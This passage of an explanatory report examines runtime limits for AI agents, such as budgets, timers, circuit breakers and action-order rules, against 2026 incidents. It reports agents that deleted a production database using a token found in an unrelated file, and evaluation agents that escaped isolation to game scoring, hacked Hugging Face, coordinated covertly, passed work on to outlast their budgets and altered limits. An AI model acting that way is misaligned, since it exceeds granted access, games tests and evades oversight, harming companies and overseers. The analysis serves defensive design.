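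The test also doesn't measure the three safeguards separately. The depth limit or the circuit breaker probably ended the protected run, since a research assistant with a budget of one call would be almost useless. The comparison also doesn't include a legitimate source with many relevant links. An agent that stops after one call uses few resources, but it may also stop when someone asks it to compare ten articles.

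A more useful experiment would run the agent with every combination of the three safeguards, on both hostile and ordinary sources. These 16 conditions would show which safeguard stops the attack and how often each one interrupts legitimate research. Until someone runs that experiment, Forcepoint's result mainly illustrates what a working hard limit does by definition. Forcepoint also sells security products, so it had an interest in showing a striking contrast.

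The limits must also stay out of the agent's control, because *I-HITL* (2026) discusses tests in which agents changed limits they could access.

### Rules about the order of actions

Timers and budgets would not catch some harmful runs, because the agent finishes quickly, spends little and never stalls. For example, a customer-service agent can reveal another customer's order with a single, otherwise normal tool call if it hasn't first confirmed who is asking.

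Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a program called Agent-C to enforce rules about order. ("Temporal" here refers to what comes before what, and has nothing to do with minutes.) A developer writes a rule, for example that the agent must successfully look up a customer's identity before it opens an order, and that the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C then does the following:

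1. It keeps a record of every tool call and its result.
2. While the model is generating a new call, it checks whether adding the call to the record would break a rule.
3. If it would, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model generate another.
4. It repeats this until the model produces an acceptable call or the permitted retries run out.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without it and GPT-5 83.7%, and both reached 100% with it. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This measure favors any method that enforces the rules, but the figures at least suggest that the restrictions did not make the agents less useful.

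The 100% result follows largely from the design, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a written rule. It can't compensate for a rule that is missing or too loose. In one example, the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Something else has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

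For an unattended agent, such rules could guard against a single destructive call that a timeout misses. The harness could require a verified backup before the agent deletes a table, or a passing test suite before it publishes a website. These conditions are easy to state in advance, unlike a general instruction to be careful.

Rules about the sequence of actions don't replace limits. An agent can follow a rule to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order and still open the same order a thousand times. Agent-C's retries also need a limit, because a model that kept proposing forbidden calls could run up a bill without carrying out any action.

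## Incidents, field data and surveys

In 2026 agents ran up unexpected bills, deleted a company's database and broke into another company's systems. Some of the harm built up over a weekend, slowly enough that almost any spending limit could have caught it, but in one case the harm reportedly took nine seconds.

### A $1,000 weekend

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. The story became public in August 2026. According to Mint, citing an interview in Fortune, his account automatically bought more tokens in steps of $1,000 and charged his card without asking him.

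A prepaid balance is a hard limit because model calls fail when the money runs out, but the automatic refill removed that limit. Maxio's staff have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no spending limit. With the refill switched off, a $200 balance would have capped his spending for the weekend at that amount.

Timers would probably have helped less. The agent was busy, so a silence timer would not have fired. A presence timer might not have fired either, because each message Jenkins sent would have restarted the countdown. He blamed some of the cost on the agent's mistakes, but he also described chatting with it as he lost control of the situation.

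Jenkins later gave simple tasks to cheaper models and used a tool that shortens replies, which he estimates can cut token use by 70%. With that saving, $1,000 would last a little over three times as long, but the account would still refill automatically when the money ran out.

### The "$1.6 million weekend"

*API Cost Protection*, a guide from the gateway vendor Zuplo, describes a far larger bill, repeating a story that the trade magazine SD Times ran in March 2026. An enterprise let agents use its contract-review service, which cost $1.58 per document. On a Friday evening, an agent's request timed out and the agent began retrying. By Monday the bill had reached $1.6 million.

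The story is unverified, doesn't name the company, and comes from an industry author, Derric Gilling. The arithmetic in Zuplo's opening summary is also wrong, since a thousand retries at $1.58 cost only $1,580. The total makes sense only if the agent sent each of a thousand contracts about a thousand times.

Even as a hypothetical, the example is useful for comparing limits. A million calls over 60 hours is about 280 a minute, which is below the limit of 500 a minute in Fastly's tutorial. The service would have cost about $26,000 an hour without exceeding that limit.

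| Limit | Cost of the weekend |
|---|---|
| 500 requests a minute | About $1.6 million |
| A circuit breaker that triggers after five timeouts in a row, then tries the service every 30 seconds | Up to about $11,400 |
| Three attempts per contract | $4,740 |
| A spending cap at twice the expected cost of the batch | $3,160 |

The circuit breaker does worse than the two simplest limits because each test of the service could cost another $1.58. The spending cap would have stopped the run after about seven minutes.

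The trouble began when a timeout ended the agent's wait for a reply, and nothing limited how often the agent could ask again. If the service was slow rather than broken, it may have finished and billed every review the agent had given up on. An idempotency key would have let the service return the finished review instead of starting another.

### A stolen key

In February 2026 someone stole an API key for Google's Gemini models from a Mexican startup with three developers. According to Zuplo, which cites The Register, the thief ran up a bill of $82,314 in 48 hours, compared with the startup's normal spending of about $180 a month.

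This was theft, and none of the startup's own agents had gone wrong. Only a cap at the provider could have limited the thief's use of the key. Turn limits, progress checks and presence timers run in the harness, which the thief bypassed completely. A gateway wouldn't have helped either, since the provider accepted the stolen key directly.

If the thief spent at a steady rate, the bill grew by about $1,715 an hour. A $400 monthly cap at the provider would have stopped the spending after 14 minutes. If the provider's cost records ran six hours behind, the thief could have spent about $10,700 before the cap took effect, which is far over the cap but only 13% of the actual bill.

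### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data, and Crane wrote that it took nine seconds.

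The nine-second figure comes from Crane's account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) repeats the figure, but its summary is AI-generated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* relies on Crane's post and uses the word "reportedly". The exact time matters little here because a single request caused all the damage.

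The agent had been doing a routine task in a test version of the system when its credentials didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

None of the usual timers or spending limits would have fired in time. A turn limit could have prevented the deletion only if it had happened to end the run just before that turn. A counter for repeated permission errors would probably not have stopped it either, since the agent went looking for another token after a single mismatch.

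Timers outside the agent might have worked. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire. If the domain token had expired when the domain work was finished, Railway would have refused the deletion request. A hosting company can also wait a day before it erases a deleted volume, so that the customer can restore it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and PocketOS's disruption lasted over 30 hours.

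Crane also reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model can write a convincing explanation of an action whether or not it matches the real cause. But if the rules were in the agent's instructions, as the list suggests, they didn't stop it from acting.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

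OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets, and many ran for several days. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend.

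The technical report by OpenAI gives most of the dates, in Universal Time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to an evaluation run, but the on-call staff advise that it doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigate after agents overload an internal service, and take that service offline |
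| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract confidential data from Hugging Face for the first time |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the evaluation runs |

The alert came eight days after the first theft of data, and staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems. The alert was about activity inside OpenAI, and staff didn't connect it to Hugging Face until the next day.

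Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An automatic pause on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, would have stopped a different run from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It would have helped only if the review that followed had led OpenAI to change the later tests.

#### What the budgets did

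OpenAI had set some of the agents' budgets far above what its products allow, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It found that agents that had been reasoning for longer were more likely to join the message board. Agents also discussed mostly difficult tasks there. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

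A tighter budget on those 198 tasks would therefore have removed much of the time in which agents were likely to go wrong. We can't tell how much it would have helped, because a hard task could cause both a long run and an attempt to cheat. A tighter budget would also have made the test less useful, since agents about to succeed and agents about to cheat can both look as if they need more time.

Limits on individual runs were also weaker because the agents cooperated, so their project could continue as long as any of them was still running. METR says the agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Some agents left tripwires that sent information to the others after their own runs had ended.

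Other agents looked for those with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own runs but might help the group. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot took a similar risk just before its time ran out, when it had little left to lose. A harness could reduce this risk by withdrawing an agent's more dangerous permissions when its budget is nearly gone.

Counting each agent's actions separately would also not have shown the scale of the attack. If the 700 agents caused all 17,000 events, they averaged only about 24 each. A circuit breaker would have had to count traffic from all the agents together. That total was large enough to notice, since agents had overloaded an internal service a week earlier.

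#### Whether a review would have caught it

The first runs in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. A presence timer that paused every run after 24 hours without review would have stopped these first runs on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the breach. But OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the message board during the attack joined in quickly, so some would have taken part before the timer paused them.

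METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of these runs, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for anyone to review properly, so the team used about $400,000 worth of model calls to have AI agents do most of the reading, and found that the agents made mistakes.

A reviewer could read a random sample instead. Suppose there were 30,000 agents. About 4% of them had used the message board by the end, so a sample of 100 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one that had. But only about 50 agents had joined a few hours after the first message, and a sample of 100 taken then would have had a 15% chance. A sample large enough to find the problem early would have been too large for people to read without help.

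OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's system because it recognized that this was unauthorized. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A pause needs a way to check that an authorized person has lifted it.

#### The stop that nobody has explained

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. This did more to slow the attack than any other event, and it may have been an accident. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped. It suspects that an outside process killed them, because so many stopped at once and none had been discussing a shared end to their budgets.

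Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although METR thinks this was partly because the agents weren't finding anything useful about the scoring. By then they had been running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for over nine hours. The remaining agents kept going until Hugging Face locked them out.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't been running on these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI also describes a timed response to alerts:

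1. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the software detects something worrying.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff don't respond within a short time.

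On 27 June the run continued after staff investigated the alert. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must pause the run. This is sensible if a pause does much less harm than a breach.

The automatic ending would rely on a timer that checks whether the people on call are present, much as a train's vigilance alerter checks on the driver. OpenAI was still building it when it published the report in August 2026. In its shorter account, OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems.

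The two half-hours could add up to a one-hour response. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first extraction of its data, but they took nearly 13 hours to spread from one server and gain administrator access across several groups of servers. If the first alert had come at the moment of the breach, a one-hour response would have been too late to protect the credentials, but early enough to prevent most of what followed.

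OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI bases the claim on its own tests on past records, run after it had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind. An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did to the June alert.

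OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification or stop safely. This might have prevented much of the trouble, because many of the agents were stuck on unsolved tasks. But it does not reliably limit a run, because it depends on the model to stop itself.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require American developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also make companies report incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

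### How long agents work between human contacts

Ordinary use looks very different from these incidents. In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

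A presence timer of 45 minutes would therefore have interrupted about one stretch in a thousand. At that rate, a company whose programmers start 5,000 stretches a day would get about five pauses a day. These would tend to fall on the longest jobs, where an interruption may be most annoying and a review most valuable. Newer models can probably work for longer, so a developer should set the timer from current logs.

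Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users did, but interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. That works only while someone is watching, and the measurements don't show how many of the 45-minute stretches were watched.

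### A survey of runaway sessions

Cognizant (2026), a large technology-services company, surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending about their organizations' agents. The respondents were directors or above, based in the US, the UK and India, and worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The survey ran online from 27 August to 5 September 2026.

| Finding | Share of organizations |
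|---|---|
| An agent session had gone beyond its expected cost or activity | 97% |
| Such sessions had a material impact on budget or operations | 36% |
| They used loop and retry breakers, which automatically stop an agent that keeps repeating itself | 32% |
| They had defined when a person steps in, for most of their workflows | 46% |
| They had gone over budget on AI projects | 72% |

The 97% counts every organization that has ever had one such session, even if that session cost only a few dollars more than planned, so it can be high even when overruns are rare. A company that has run 1,000 independent sessions would have a 97% chance of at least one overrun if only 0.35% of sessions went over. The survey doesn't report the share of sessions that went over, which a developer would need to choose a timeout.

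The 36% figure is more informative because it counts only cases with real consequences, though each respondent decided what counted as material. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the invitations went by email to people with a good view of their company's AI spending, and those who had dealt with a large bill may have been more likely to answer.

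Loop and retry breakers were the least common safeguards in the survey. The 68% of organizations without them may still have turn limits or spending caps, which would also eventually stop a loop. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.7% of projects in which Hou and colleagues confirmed an unlimited loop, since a company can lack a loop breaker without having an unlimited loop in its code.

Cognizant doesn't report whether organizations with loop breakers had fewer damaging sessions than those without. It acknowledges that its results don't prove that runaway sessions caused the budget overruns. The article ends by promoting Cognizant's product for controlling AI costs, so the company benefits if readers conclude that such controls are missing.

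### What incident reports leave out

Automatic stops rarely make the news when they work. Suppose a timer stops 100 runs in a month, 80 of which had hung and would each have wasted $20 by morning. The company has saved $1,600, which it has no reason to announce. If the timer fails once and the run costs $50,000, the press may report it within days. We can't use published incidents to estimate how often limits fail, because nobody knows how many times they worked.

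False stops are just as hard to count. The other 20 runs in this example would have finished if they had not been stopped, but their owners probably just restarted them. GenBrain AI's account of its idle agents is unusual.

Even a detailed investigation can omit the information that designers of limits need most. OpenAI removed figures about the agents' budgets from METR's report, and METR's work did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Readers can learn that longer runs were riskier, but not what budget would have been safe. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

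Estimates of what a limit would have saved also assume that the agent would have behaved the same with the limit in place. That assumption is safe for a simple retry loop, but much less safe for agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which passed work to each other when their budgets ran low.

Companies could get better evidence from their own logs by recording every automatic stop, what triggered it, and what the agent had spent and changed by then. They could then resume a random sample of the stopped runs, with a person watching, and count how many finish properly. That would measure the rate of false stops directly, and publishing the rate would embarrass a company far less than publishing a breach.
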